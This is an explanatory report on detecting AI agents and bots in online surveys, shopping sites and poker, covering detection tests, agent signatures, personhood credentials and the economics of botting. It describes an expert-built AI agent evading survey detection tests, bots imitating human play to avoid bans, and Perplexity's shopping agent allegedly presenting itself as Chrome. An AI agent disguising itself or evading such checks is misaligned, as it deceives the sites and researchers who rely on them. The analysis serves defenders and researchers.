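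At Westwood's estimate of about $0.05 per completed survey, running the model for 52 respondents would cost $2.60. He acknowledges that an attacker would also need accounts on the survey panel, and that the panel would have to select them. If a panel has 100,000 members and invites 1,600 at random, the attacker would need about 1,000 fake members to get 16 into the poll. A survey open to anyone who clicks on a link is much easier to distort, while polls that recruit people by postal address are probably immune.

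### How many respondents fail AI tests

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, put 12 tests for detecting AI into one survey and gave it to 211 people in person, to several AI agents and to respondents on seven platforms. They used the in-person group to measure a false positive rate, which most claims about bots in surveys lack. Some tests were useless because more than 16 percent of real people failed them, and others because hardly any people or agents did.

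Five tests worked. The best one analyzed how respondents typed, including their speed, rhythm and pasting. The others were a difficult multi-part question, two instructions in transparent text that only software would read, and reCAPTCHA's background score. The researchers counted anyone who failed any of these tests as a possible AI.

| Respondents | Failed the typing test | Failed any of the five tests |
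| --- | --- | --- |
| People tested in person | 0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 37.0% | 41.0% |

The differences between neighbouring platforms could easily be chance, since Cint's 11.8 percent is only nine people out of 76. The gap between Prolific and MTurk is far too large to be chance.

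If the tests caught every agent and wrongly flagged 2.4 percent of people everywhere, about 40 percent of the MTurk respondents and 4 percent of those on Prolific would be AI agents. Both assumptions are doubtful. The true figures may be lower because people at home can look up answers and paste text, which could get more of them wrongly flagged than in the in-person group, who could not easily do this with a research assistant nearby. The figures could also be higher if some agents passed.

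Zhang and colleagues had independent experts build six agents to get past the survey without knowing its contents, and the tests caught all six. A seventh expert knew every test and could practise on the survey. The four tests that this expert's agent tried to evade never caught it, but the agent took 22.5 minutes to complete the survey, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23, while the survey paid $1.

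The researchers conclude that such an agent could not earn money from surveys. That is convincing for ordinary fraud at current prices, but someone who wants to influence a poll doesn't need to make a profit. At $6.23 each, 52 completed surveys would cost about $324, which is very little for a political campaign or a foreign government. Getting the accounts would probably be harder. Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to vary the tests, because knowing them made such a difference. PokerStars presumably had a similar reason for refusing to tell Mazur how it caught bots.

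### Replies from survey researchers and panel companies

The panel company Verasight responded to Westwood within weeks with *Solving the "existential threat of large language models to online survey research"* (2025). The company accepted that AI agents could bias results without researchers noticing, but argued that solutions exist. Almost a year later, 8.6 percent of Verasight's respondents failed at least one of Zhang and colleagues' tests.

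Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) made a more detailed objection in *Reply to Westwood*, which was rejected in May by the journal that published Westwood's study. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. They argue that Westwood mixed up three things: people who get help from AI, an agent that completes a survey when a person gives it the link, and an agent that operates on a panel by itself. In their view, Westwood showed only the second. An agent on a managed panel would also have to build up a credible account history and get past device checks and searches for coordinated behaviour.

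This is a strong argument for platforms that really do those things, and Prolific's low failure rate in the later study supports it. It has little bearing on a platform where 41 percent of respondents fail. Rothschild and colleagues also object that Westwood withheld his code. According to a draft of his paper, he released the code that generates the answers and withheld only the scripts that submit them.

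A long-lived account also makes identity checks affordable. A hypothetical $2 check would more than double the cost of a single $1.50 survey, but would add only two cents per survey for someone who completes 100.

Identity checks don't stop verified people from letting an AI write their answers. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* quotes Prolific's advertisement for "100% human, ID-checked participants", then describes a pilot study in which 45 percent of people recruited there tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. Some may only have wanted to translate the question or save their answer. Zhang and colleagues warn that their tests may miss people who use AI to improve their own answers, so a low failure rate doesn't rule out that kind of use.

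A strange answer isn't always a sign of AI, either. Litman found that many apparent bots were people in other countries who spoke little English and wanted the payment. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* quotes Natalia Pinzón, who studies the integrity of survey data, as saying that coordinated human fraud is part of a broader challenge. An identity check could stop some of these people, but not those who had bought or rented a verified account.

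Westwood considered identity checks, but noted that they raise privacy concerns and can't guarantee that the person who starts a survey is the one who completes it. He thought software that takes over the screen, as some exam programs do, was probably unworkable because so many people now answer surveys on their phones.

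## Signed agents and proof of personhood

Unlike poker sites, many websites want some agents as customers and refuse others, and one shop may accept an agent that another refuses. These sites need to know which agent is visiting, and the simplest way is for its operator to tell them. A site that wants one account per person instead needs a credential that a program can't obtain by itself.

### Amazon against Perplexity

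Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional AI agent, the Assistant, that can shop for its user. *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), a US appeals court opinion, explains that the browser runs on the user's computer. The Assistant takes screenshots of the Amazon page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next.

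Before the launch, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use its store. The dispute centers on the user-agent string, a line of text that identifies a browser to websites. A string that identified the Assistant would have let Amazon block it, and Perplexity chose not to use one. In a letter of October 31, 2025, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of concealing the agent by presenting Comet as Google Chrome. The companies still disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly changed the string after Amazon first blocked the Assistant.

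Amazon argues that a company offering to buy things from another business should do so openly and accept a refusal, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. It also objects that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages. Perplexity argues that the Assistant is the customer's tool, like a browser that fills in an address at checkout, and has no intentions apart from the customer's. Perplexity called Amazon's legal threats "bullying", according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). Amazon also has a commercial interest, because it launched its own AI agents in 2025.

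Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. On March 9, 2026, a district court temporarily barred the Assistant from the store. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judge thought Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised the access, even if its customers had.

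The appeals court lifted the ban on August 4. The anti-hacking law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges wrote that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly, so the court concluded that the customer had accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help. The court added that keeping the ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). Civil liberties groups had warned the court that Amazon's reading of the law would discourage journalists and researchers who use automated tools (the Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI*, 2026). Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but on September 10 the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again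 Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

Perplexity's win is narrow, because the ruling concerns a temporary ban under hacking law and doesn't oblige Amazon to serve agents. It also may not help an agent whose browser runs on its developer's servers, because those servers would contact Amazon directly.

Amazon has since switched from hacking law to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on September 21 Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had also just blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, with a message saying that an unauthorised agent "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed". Both moves rely on contract law, which fits the appeals court's reasoning quite well, because if the customer is the one accessing the store, the customer's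 agreement with Amazon is what matters.

Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, so Amazon must have recognised the agent another way. Amazon could have blocked Muse more easily if it had identified itself. An operator that expects a refusal therefore has little reason to identify its agent, unless other sites offer something in return, such as easier access.

### How an agent signs its requests

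A user-agent string is weak evidence even when an agent sends one, because any program can copy it. Network addresses are not much better, since many agents run on rented cloud servers whose addresses belong to someone else. Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, uses cryptographic signatures instead. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the procedure:

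1. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a web address it controls.
2. For each request, the agent uses the private key to compute a signature. The signature covers the name of the site it is visiting, the address of the public key, and the times at which the signature was made and will expire.
3. The site fetches the public key, or uses a saved copy, and checks the signature. Anyone with the public key can check a signature, but only someone with the private key can make one.
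4. The site applies its own policy to that operator's address. It can let the agent in, limit how many pages it may open, or block it.

A valid signature proves only that someone holding the operator's private key signed the parts of the request it covers. Meunier and Major stress that it doesn't show who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether the request is authorised. It doesn't identify the customer either. An operator with a bad reputation can publish a new key at a new address, although a site can treat unfamiliar addresses with more suspicion.

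Signatures can also be copied. If a signature covers only the site's name, anyone who sees the request can reuse the signature in a different request to the same site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. Cloudflare recommends about one minute, according to *web-bot-auth*, a blog post about the protocol. Agents can also limit reuse by signing more of the request, such as the particular page. Patton, a Cloudflare engineer, wrote to the standards group responsible for the underlying signature method that he and a colleague feared the method might not be secure enough for this use. They proposed tying each signature to one encrypted connection so that a copy wouldn't work on another.

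Even a perfectly secure signature would help only with agents that sign:

| What arrives | What the site can conclude |
| --- | --- |
| A valid signature from a familiar address | The request comes from a holder of that operator's key |
| A valid signature from an unfamiliar address | Software signed the request, but its operator has no record with the site |
| A signature that fails the check | The request is faulty, or someone is making a false claim |
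| No signature | The visitor may be a person, or an agent that doesn't sign |

The last row matters most for detection. Suppose a shop gets 1,000 visits, 900 from people and 100 from agents, and 40 of the agents sign. Agents still make 60 of the 960 unsigned visits, or about 6 percent, compared with 10 percent of all visits. The shop lets in those 60 agents if it accepts every unsigned visitor, and turns away 900 people if it blocks them all. The 60 probably include most of the agents it would want to refuse, because their operators gain the least by signing. Meunier and Major accept this limit and say their protocol is for "honest clients that want to be recognised across requests". To find the other agents, the shop still has to examine visitors' behaviour, and it will misclassify some of them.

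Signing can still prevent some of those errors. Visa's *From bot to buyer* notes that purchases by agents often look like the fraud that older systems are set up to block. A shop can exempt the signed agents it trusts and keep its strict checks for everyone else.

### Adoption in 2026

Sites can already use Web Bot Auth, although the standard is unfinished. According to the same blog post, Cloudflare verifies the signatures in its firewall and bot-management products. Cloudflare also runs a programme for signed agents, so websites that use its services don't have to write the checking software. The post also says that the working group was due to submit its main specifications for approval by April 30, 2026. The document was still a draft in September.

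In October 2025, Visa introduced the Trusted Agent Protocol for shopping (Visa, 2025). According to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, it lets merchants use cryptography to recognise "Visa-approved AI agents". Under Web Bot Auth, anyone can publish a key, and each site has to decide which operators to trust. Under Visa's protocol, a small shop can rely on Visa's approval instead. This is less work for the shop, but it gives Visa considerable influence over which agents can buy things.

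Early in the rollout, four US partners were making agent purchases in closed pilots, according to Digital Transactions. By July 2026, Visa was telling reporters that "a couple of marquee merchants" in Europe had fully integrated the protocol. Cloudflare and its competitor Akamai also support it (Payment Expert, 2026). Adoption has begun, but a couple of large merchants are a very small part of European retail, so an unsigned shopping agent in 2026 may come from a developer who hasn't started signing yet.

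### How a personhood credential works

People who run a forum or survey and want to hear from separate people need to know that 500 accounts belong to 500 people, preferably without learning their names. Knowing which agents are honest does little to help with this. Researchers have worked on anonymous credentials since the 1980s. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) developed the idea into a response to AI agents. They based it on two things they thought AI couldn't do: pass as a human offline and break modern cryptography.

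Such a credential, also called proof of personhood, works in three steps:

1. *Issue.* A government or other organisation checks that the applicant is a real person. At least part of the evidence comes from the physical world, such as an appointment or a passport.
2. *Limit.* The issuer checks that it hasn't already given this person a credential. It also requires the holder to renew the credential or prove their identity again from time to time.
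3. *Unlinkable use.* The holder's device proves to a website that it has a valid credential without revealing which one. The website gets a pseudonym that works only there.

The third step relies on a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In one simple design, the device holds a secret number *k* that the issuer never sees, and computes

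pseudonym = *H*(*k*, website),

where *H* is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The proof shows that *k* belongs to a valid credential. If the holder tries to open a second account on the same forum, the pseudonym comes out the same, and the forum can refuse. A different website gets an unrelated pseudonym, so the two sites can't match their records, even with the issuer's help.

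Adler and colleagues want several issuers, each giving a person at most one credential. If a site accepts *r* issuers and allows *a* accounts per credential, one person can open at most *r* × *a* accounts. With five issuers and one account per credential, the limit is five. At that limit, whoever created the 1,811 Polymarket wallets in 18 minutes would have needed credentials from at least 363 people.

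The credential doesn't show that a person is using the account. Adler and colleagues give the example of someone who hands a verified dating profile to an AI agent to deceive other users. The scheme limits that person to one profile instead of hundreds, but a site that forbids agents still has to look for signs of them, such as an account that is active at all hours. On a site that allows agents, a user could link an agent to their credential to show that it acts for a real person. The site could then suspend the credential if the agent caused harm, without learning the user's name.

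Some systems of this kind were already running in 2024. Adler and colleagues cite British Columbia's Person Credential as a particularly relevant example. The best-known private system is Worldcoin, renamed World later that year, which is linked to a cryptocurrency and scans people's irises to check that they haven't enrolled before. Some governments restricted its data collection, saying it broke local law, and later lifted some of the restrictions. Adler and colleagues did not assess whether Worldcoin and similar systems meet their two requirements, the limit per person and unlinkable use.

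### Sale, exclusion, privacy and control

People can lend or sell these credentials, as they do verified poker accounts. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", where people verify accounts and pass them to AI agents, if websites don't limit how often a credential can be used. They propose setting such limits and requiring regular renewal, which would make it harder to run many accounts because each one uses up a real person's allowance. But someone who never intended to join a forum loses nothing by selling their place there. Selling is also easier when a credential's uses can't be linked across sites, because a ban from that forum doesn't affect the seller's accounts elsewhere. The limit is therefore most useful on sites where people value their own account, and least useful for a one-off survey.

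A credential can also exclude people. About 850 million people have no official identity document, and refugees may struggle to get or keep one. Adler and colleagues reply that issuers could accept other kinds of evidence, and that websites could require a credential only for extra features. They add that 3.3 billion people lack an official digital identity for online transactions, and that a personhood credential might be easier to get than one. This answer is reasonable for a shop that offers a free trial to each verified person, but it works less well for a forum. A forum that lets unverified people post also lets unverified bots post, and if readers learn to ignore unverified posts, people without credentials lose their audience.

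The cryptography gives people strong protection against an issuer following them from site to site, but it covers only the credential. Websites can still recognise visitors by their browser fingerprint, as Adler and colleagues acknowledge. A dishonest site might also ask for a photo of a passport, supposedly to renew the credential. People who don't understand or trust the system may keep quiet online even if nobody can trace them.

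Issuers would also have a lot of power. A government could refuse credentials to dissidents, and a dishonest issuer could issue itself thousands of credentials for people who don't exist. Adler and colleagues propose audits, public source code, democratic oversight and a choice of issuers. Someone refused by one issuer could then try another, provided that websites accept it. But each additional issuer raises the number of accounts one person can open, and is one more organisation that websites have to trust. Websites would struggle to spot fake credentials, because they can check only that a credential is valid, so the issuer's auditors would have to catch the fakes.

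### Proving that a language model took part

As websites open services to AI agents, some will want to keep out simple scripts that pretend to be agents. A script can flood a service with junk at almost no cost, whereas running an agent means paying for a language model's computation. A signature doesn't prove that the sender is an agent, because a script can use an agent's key. *Proof-of-Agentness*, by Xu and Li, therefore proposes asking for evidence that a language model took part in the interaction.

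In the active version, the website sends a report of roughly 600 to 1,100 words and a question about it. One report describes laboratory measurements of several substances, scattered among irrelevant figures, and the question asks which of two receptors had the higher value on one measure. The website generates the report from stored data, so it already knows the answer. Xu and Li gave 100 such questions to eight language models and two text-processing scripts:

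| Client | Correct answers | Typical time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eight language models | 85–100%, average 96.5% | 1.4–6.1 seconds |
| Script that looks for nearby matching words | 21% | 3 milliseconds |
| Script that extracts simple relations | 4% | 2 milliseconds |

The better script answers 21 percent of questions correctly, which is a problem if the website allows retries. With five independent questions, it would get at least one right 69 percent of the time (1 − 0.79⁵). The website could require several correct answers or, as Xu and Li suggest, screen out questions that simple scripts can solve. A client can also use a model for the test and a script for everything afterwards, which is a harder problem. The test takes an average of 1,647 tokens, the units of text that a model processes, or fewer than two tokens per request if the client then makes 1,000 scripted requests. More frequent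 tests would make the client use more tokens, but would also slow down honest agents.

Xu and Li didn't test the questions on people, who could presumably answer many of them, though far more slowly. So a correct answer is evidence that the respondent isn't a simple script, but not by itself evidence that it isn't a person.

The passive version does include people. Twelve participants, three types of agent and several types of bot shopped for computer accessories on a test website, and the researchers recorded 40 features of their browsers and behaviour. They trained four classifiers on two shopping tasks and tested them on a third, using different people for training and testing. The tests covered 600 visits:

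| Classifier | Human visits correct (of 24) | Bots labelled as agents (of 360) | Agents labelled as bots (of 216) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 24 | 47 | 0 |
| Support vector machine | 24 | 46 | 0 |
| XGBoost | 24 | 0 | 7 |
| Random forest | 24 | 0 | 0 |

None of the classifiers labeled a bot or an agent as a person, even though one bot used the computer's own mouse and keyboard input to pose as a human. This is mildly encouraging because Choudhary and colleagues had expected agents using a different input route to evade their detector. But the classifiers' training data included that bot, and a website would have no such data for a new disguise.

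The perfect score on human visits is much weaker evidence. The 24 visits were not independent, because they came from only four people, who each did three tasks twice. Even if they had been independent, the calculation used for Kang and colleagues' 30 people would rule out only false positive rates above about 12 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If each person's visits are so alike that they amount to a single trial, the data can't rule out even a 50 percent rate, since with that rate four people would all pass about 6 percent of the time.

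## How bot operators adapted and when botting pays

With enough time or money, a bot operator can get past most of the defences described so far. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the bot wins before the site bans it and what the operator loses in the ban. It wasn't worthwhile for most of the hobbyists who ran early bots, but some of the organisations that followed them did much better.

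### Hobbyists and off-the-shelf bots

*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're a Bot* (Kushner, 2005) described an early bot, CptPokr, playing limit hold'em against nine opponents at PartyPoker. At the time, an estimated 1.8 million people a month played online poker for money.

Winning was hard, partly because of the rake. Mazur reports in *How do you measure a poker bot’s success?* that in the $11 one-on-one tournaments his bot played in its last full month, a loss cost $11.50, including a 50-cent fee, and a win brought in $10.50. The bot therefore had to win 52.3 percent of its games (11.5/22) to break even. An Italian article that Mazur reposted puts the month's profit at $480, apparently from 500 games, which would take a win rate of about 56.6 percent. A break-even bot would do that well by luck about one month in 40, so Mazur's was probably a winning player, though the profit was a poor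 return on nearly two years of work.

Many hobbyists didn't run bots for the money. When Mazur told PokerStars that he had liked the challenge, the head of security replied that the same was true of "the vast majority of people who develop and run bots". Matr0x, one of five people building bots together, told TechRadar that he would still be doing it for play money. A site can't deter such people by making bots unprofitable, but a hobbyist does limited damage. According to the Italian article, Mazur never ran his bot at more than three tables at once, because he wanted to watch it and answer the chat himself.

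Commercial bots let people run a bot without writing any software. If each of Shanky's 5,000 copies sold once at the list price of $129, the company took in $645,000, whether or not its customers won. Most of those customers probably lost money. Darse Billings, a consultant to PokerStars and Full Tilt, told Dance in 2011 that more than 90 percent of bots were losing money.

Selling one program to thousands of people also lets a site ban many of the buyers at once if it learns to recognise the program. Sites can also break the software. Mazur noticed that the PokerStars game window sometimes changed size slightly, which confused his bot. He found a fix, but told PokerStars that such changes would disable most commercial bots. Patrickson reports that ACR Poker now updates its client regularly to disrupt bots that read the screen. Each update makes more work for bot developers, although a commercial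 seller can fix the program once for all its customers.

Shanky's co-founder, Brian Jetter, thought that banning more than 400 of his customers had cost Full Tilt a lot of money. He estimated that the site seized over $50,000, or about $125 a customer, but gave up at least $70,000 a month in revenue. Jetter didn't count the human customers who might have quit if the bots had stayed, and he had an obvious interest in persuading other sites to tolerate his product. Still, if most of the bots were losing, some of their money was going to honest players as well as to the site in rake.

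### Bot Farm Corporation

*The Russian Bot Army That Conquered Online Poker* (Chellel, Rudnitsky and Swarovskaya, 2024) describes a much more successful operation, started by students in the Siberian city of Omsk. According to an extract on Longreads, the students were organised before they had a bot. They borrowed money from their parents and staked friends in return for a cut of the profits. They practised with dried pasta for chips, and only the winner got a meal. A university lecturer taught them probability unofficially. Within a year or two, about 50 students came to the dormitory each evening to play through the night against opponents including Americans just home from work.

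The group then built a bot it called "the brain". In Bloomberg's podcast about the investigation, *The Geniuses Who Invented the World’s Best Poker Bots*, Kit Chellel says the bot beat programs from Carnegie Mellon and the University of Alberta in computer poker contests in 2012 and 2013. At first, the students and a few friends ran it themselves. They later franchised it to partners, who ran their own bot farms and gave the group a share of the winnings. Poker players called the network Bot Farm Corporation, or BF Corp. It eventually had outside investors, advice from professional players and a personnel department that recruited from top Russian universities, according to PokerNews' *Behind the Curtain*, an interview with Chellel.

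A franchise is harder to trace than a single farm. If partners use their own computers and bank accounts, a site that traces shared devices and payments finds only one partner's accounts. But accounts across the franchise share a playing style unless the developers vary it. *What Does PartyPoker Do To Catch and Stop Cheaters?* reports that partypoker's security team starts with players who play a great deal, players whose decisions are close to perfect, and groups of players with very similar statistics.

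Perfect play would therefore have been a liability for BF Corp. Chellel told PokerNews that software that plays basically unbeatable poker isn't difficult to use. The developers' real skill was building a bot that "wins just enough and looks like a human".

Customers complained about the bots, and poker sites improved their detection. The developers found ways around it, but eventually they gave up the franchise and sold the bot to anyone who would pay. This moved the risk of bans to the buyers. Under the franchise, BF Corp lost income whenever a site banned a partner's accounts, whereas after a sale it already had the buyer's money.

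### Deeplay and bots that work for the house

In 2020 the group started Deeplay, a company that sells bots to poker operators. These "liquidity bots" fill empty tables, because customers who find no game tend to leave. Chellel found that some poker clubs, private groups that run their own games, were inviting bots to play. He told PokerNews that operators can adjust how often the bots win, so that customers win enough to keep playing but lose in the long run.

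Clubs were the main buyers of such bots. Chellel thinks new poker sites are "definitely" using them too, but he infers this from the sites' need for full tables and doesn't name any site he caught doing it.

A poker site that runs its own bots has no reason to look for them, and it controls the records that would expose them. Players with enough hand histories may still find the bots, but they can't tell from the play whether the bots belong to the site or to an intruder. The players' lists of suspects at QQPK didn't settle that question either.

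Three of the developers met Chellel in Armenia. When he asked whether their bots had changed poker for good, one replied, "we're in a capitalism game". They also told him that they now wanted to be part of the solution, and proposed matching customers with opponents of similar style so that newcomers wouldn't immediately face professionals.

In June 2025, a WPT Global representative said the site had evidence that Hand2Note, a tracking program, had "integrated with Deeplay/Botfarm" to collect data, improve the bots' training and run the bots (Brzozowski, 2025, *WPT Global Poker Bot Controversy*). If so, records that honest players gathered to study the game may have helped train the bots they were playing against. But the article includes neither the evidence nor a reply from Hand2Note or Deeplay. WPT Global was also under pressure at the time, because the player who had reported more than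 130 suspected bots to it had just gone public about months of delay.

### The leak of 2020

Records leaked in August 2020 include some figures for a bot farm's income. According to SEON's *Worried a poker bot farm is hiding on your iGaming site?*, the 44 gigabytes of records covered 60,000 sessions on 50 poker sites and showed $3 million in winnings and $675,000 in rakeback, the part of the rake that sites return to regular customers. SEON sells fraud detection to gambling companies and based its account on one by VIP Grinders, a website that earns commissions by referring players to poker sites. Neither account is an independent check on the records.

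The figures are at least plausible. They come to $50 in winnings per session. If a session was an eight-hour shift at 280 hands an hour, that is 2.2 cents a hand, plus another half a cent in rakeback. At a table with a $1 big blind, near the middle of the range where most of the bots played, 2.2 cents a hand is less than half a strong professional's win rate. Rakeback alone would have brought in about $11 a shift, so a bot that only broke even at the table could still have earned something.

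This farm ran its bots on accounts in the names of real people who had sold their documents. An employee came in each day to start the bots and check on them, and the bots mostly played from nine to five, Monday to Friday. A site looking for accounts that play around the clock would have missed them, but SEON argues that the office hours were suspicious, as were the accounts' email addresses, which followed similar patterns.

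### What an account has to earn

A simple formula shows what the site and the operator can each change. If a bot wins *w* per hand and plays *h* hands before the ban, the expected profit from its account is

*wh* − *c* − *b*,

where *c* is the cost of getting the account and *b* is the balance the site seizes. With invented values of $0.03 a hand, $200 for the account and $300 seized, the bot breaks even after 500/0.03, or about 16,700 hands. That takes about 60 hours at four tables.

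Suppose the ban normally comes after 50,000 hands:

| What the site changes | Hands to break even | Profit per account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 16,700 | $1,000 |
| Bans the bot after 25,000 hands | 16,700 | $250 |
| Makes an account cost $500 | 26,700 | $700 |
| Seizes $1,000 | 40,000 | $300 |

Halving the number of hands cuts the profit by three-quarters, because the operator still loses $500 at the end. To eliminate the profit, the site has to ban the bot within 16,700 hands, raise the cost of an account to $1,200, or seize $1,300.

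Real seizures can be larger than $300. Payment Expert's *Firm but fair partypoker terminates 277 bot accounts* (2019) reports that partypoker redistributed $735,000 after closing those accounts, an average of about $2,650 per account. 888poker (2024) recovered $362,893, or about $2,250 per account, after blocking 161 accounts in 2023 for using bots or real-time assistance. With a seizure of $2,650, the invented bot would need 95,000 hands to break even.

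But a site can only seize what is in the account, so the owner of a bot that is caught early loses little. A bot that started with $300 and won three cents a hand would need about 78,000 hands to reach $2,650, even if its owner never made a withdrawal. The averages from partypoker and 888poker therefore probably reflect accounts that had played for a long time or for higher stakes.

They also do nothing against an operator who leaves before the ban. With no balance to lose, the invented bot breaks even after only 6,700 hands, or one day of continuous play at four tables. Chellel expects such "burner accounts" to survive any detection method that needs many hands. A review before the first withdrawal would help, but only if the site can identify a bot from so few hands.

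Operators can change the terms of the formula too, but each adaptation has a price:

| Adaptation | What the operator gains | What it costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitating human input | More hands before the ban | Development time, and sometimes slower play |
| Spreading play over accounts | Less evidence against each one | More accounts |
| Putting a person in front | Someone to pass checks and answer questions | Wages or a share of the winnings |
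| Winning less | Less conspicuous play | Lower winnings per hand |

A bot can make more money by winning less per hand if it lasts longer as a result. If the invented bot cuts its winnings from three cents a hand to two and lasts for 100,000 hands instead of 50,000, its profit rises from $1,000 to $1,500. The site's other customers together lose $2,000 to the account instead of $1,500.

The formula also helps explain why farms replaced hobbyists. At a table with a $1 big blind, the standard deviation of a single account's winnings over 50,000 hands is about $2,000. An operator who expects to make $1,000 therefore loses money about 31 percent of the time. With 100 accounts and independent results, the expected profit is $100,000 and the standard deviation is only $20,000. Unlike a hobbyist with one account, a farm can treat bans and bad luck as ordinary expenses and spread the cost of developing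 the bot over all its accounts.

### Building the operator's costs into the detector

Ordinary detectors are built on the assumption that future bots will look like the ones in the training data. *Adversarial Classification*, a 2004 paper by Nilesh Dalvi and four colleagues, dropped that assumption and tested its method on spam filters. It treated detection as a game in which the adversary can change how it looks, at a cost. In that game, a bot operator will change the bot's features from *x* to *x*′ if the detector would accept *x*′ and the change costs less than the operator gains from acceptance. If several changes would work, the operator chooses the one with the lowest cost.

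The defender can predict these changes and recalculate how often bots will show each innocent-looking pattern:

P(*x*′ | bot, after adapting) = Σ P(*x* | bot, before adapting),

where the sum covers every *x* that operators would turn into *x*′, along with *x*′ itself.

A hypothetical site has 9,800 human players and 200 bots. At first, 180 of the bots and 98 of the people play more than 16 hours a day. Only about one in 490 of the accounts with shorter hours is a bot. The site then starts banning accounts that play too long. Operators shorten the hours of 120 of the 180 bots because doing so costs them less than a ban would. Now one in 70 of the accounts with shorter hours is a bot. If the site still relied on its old data, it would greatly overestimate how strongly a normal schedule indicates that a player is human.

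The rule never catches those 120 bots, but it makes them play fewer hands a day. A test that is expensive to evade reduces the operator's profit whether or not it catches the bots. A test soon stops being useful if a developer can evade it with a small software update.

In the tests on spam, a filter that allowed for such changes did much better than an ordinary one against adversaries that adapted. But Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each side knew the other's costs and that the adversary knew how the detector worked. Poker sites try to keep such information from bot operators. Mazur made his bot's clicks resemble his own, but later decided that the effort had mostly been unnecessary. Secrecy can lead operators to spend time disguising behavior that a site never checks, but it also prevents outsiders from finding weaknesses in the site's tests.

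### When one action is enough

A poker bot has to play thousands of hands to earn back the cost of its account, but an AI agent that buys a scarce ticket may do so with one purchase. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an operator gains $100 by reselling the ticket, an account costs $2 and the model costs $1 per attempt. If every failed attempt uses up an account, the operator profits when more than about 3 percent of attempts succeed. If a detector stops 95 percent of attempts, the operator still makes an average profit of about $2 per attempt.

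Now suppose an account costs $20. The operator needs a success rate of 21 percent to break even, and with the detector unchanged, the profit becomes a loss of $16 per attempt.

A detector that needs a long history can't stop a new account's first purchase. It may still help if the seller can cancel the ticket afterwards, since the operator then risks losing the $100 as well. A fake review is harder to undo, because deleting it a week later doesn't reverse the sales it has already influenced.

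A fall in the cost of running the model can also make botting suddenly profitable. At the 38 cents a hand that GPT-5.4 cost in the GTO Wizard test, an agent that won three cents a hand would lose money however long it escaped detection. If the model cost one cent a hand, the agent would break even after 25,000 hands, assuming the same $500 for the account and seizure. At a tenth of a cent, it would break even after about 17,200 hands, nearly as soon as a bot with no running costs. Once the model costs much less per hand than the agent wins, further price cuts make little difference, and the site has to rely on faster bans, more expensive accounts or larger seizures.

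AI agents may become profitable in paid surveys sooner than in poker. In the survey tests by Zhang and colleagues, the agent whose builder knew the defences cost $6.23 to run, while the survey paid $1. If that cost halved every six months and the tests stayed the same, the agent would start making a profit after about 16 months. If the survey company doubled its payment to attract more people, that would take only about ten months.

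## From suspicion to a ban

Most tests for bots give weak evidence, so a poker site usually combines several before it bans anyone. One way to do this is with likelihood ratios. The likelihood ratio (LR) of a sign is the share of bots that show it divided by the share of people who show it. If 60 percent of bots and 3 percent of people have decision times unrelated to difficulty, the ratio is 20, so seeing this sign multiplies the odds that the account is a bot by 20. With several signs, the site multiplies the ratios:

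odds after = odds before × LR₁ × LR₂ × LR₃

This works only if the signs are independent. A person who shows one sign must be no more likely than other people to show the next, and the same must hold among bots.

### Three signs with one cause

Suppose a site has 1,000 bots and 99,000 human players, so the odds before any test are 1 to 99. It checks three signs, with invented rates:

| Sign | Bots that show it | People who show it | Likelihood ratio |
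| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision times unrelated to difficulty | 60% | 3% | 20 |
| No pointer movement before clicks | 50% | 5% | 10 |
| More than 12 hours of play a day | 40% | 4% | 10 |

Together, the three signs multiply the odds that an account is a bot by 2,000, to about 20 to 1, so an account that shows all three appears to have a 95 percent chance of being a bot. If the signs were independent, 120 bots and six people would show all three.

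But the site can't multiply the rates in the table, even though each is correct, because a professional who plays a dozen tables with keyboard shortcuts could easily show all three signs. If half of the people with the first sign also have the second, and a fifth of those with both also have the third, then 297 people show all three, and an account that shows them is a bot only 29 percent of the time.

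To avoid this mistake, the site can count how many verified people show the whole combination. It can also look for evidence with a different cause. A shared bank account with a banned bot, for instance, doesn't depend on how many tables someone plays.

### The same detector at different base rates

Even when a site knows a detector's error rates, the share of correct flags depends on how common bots are. Take a detector that catches 90 percent of bots, and apply it to 100,000 accounts or visits:

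| Share automated | False positive rate | Bots flagged | People flagged | Flags that are correct |
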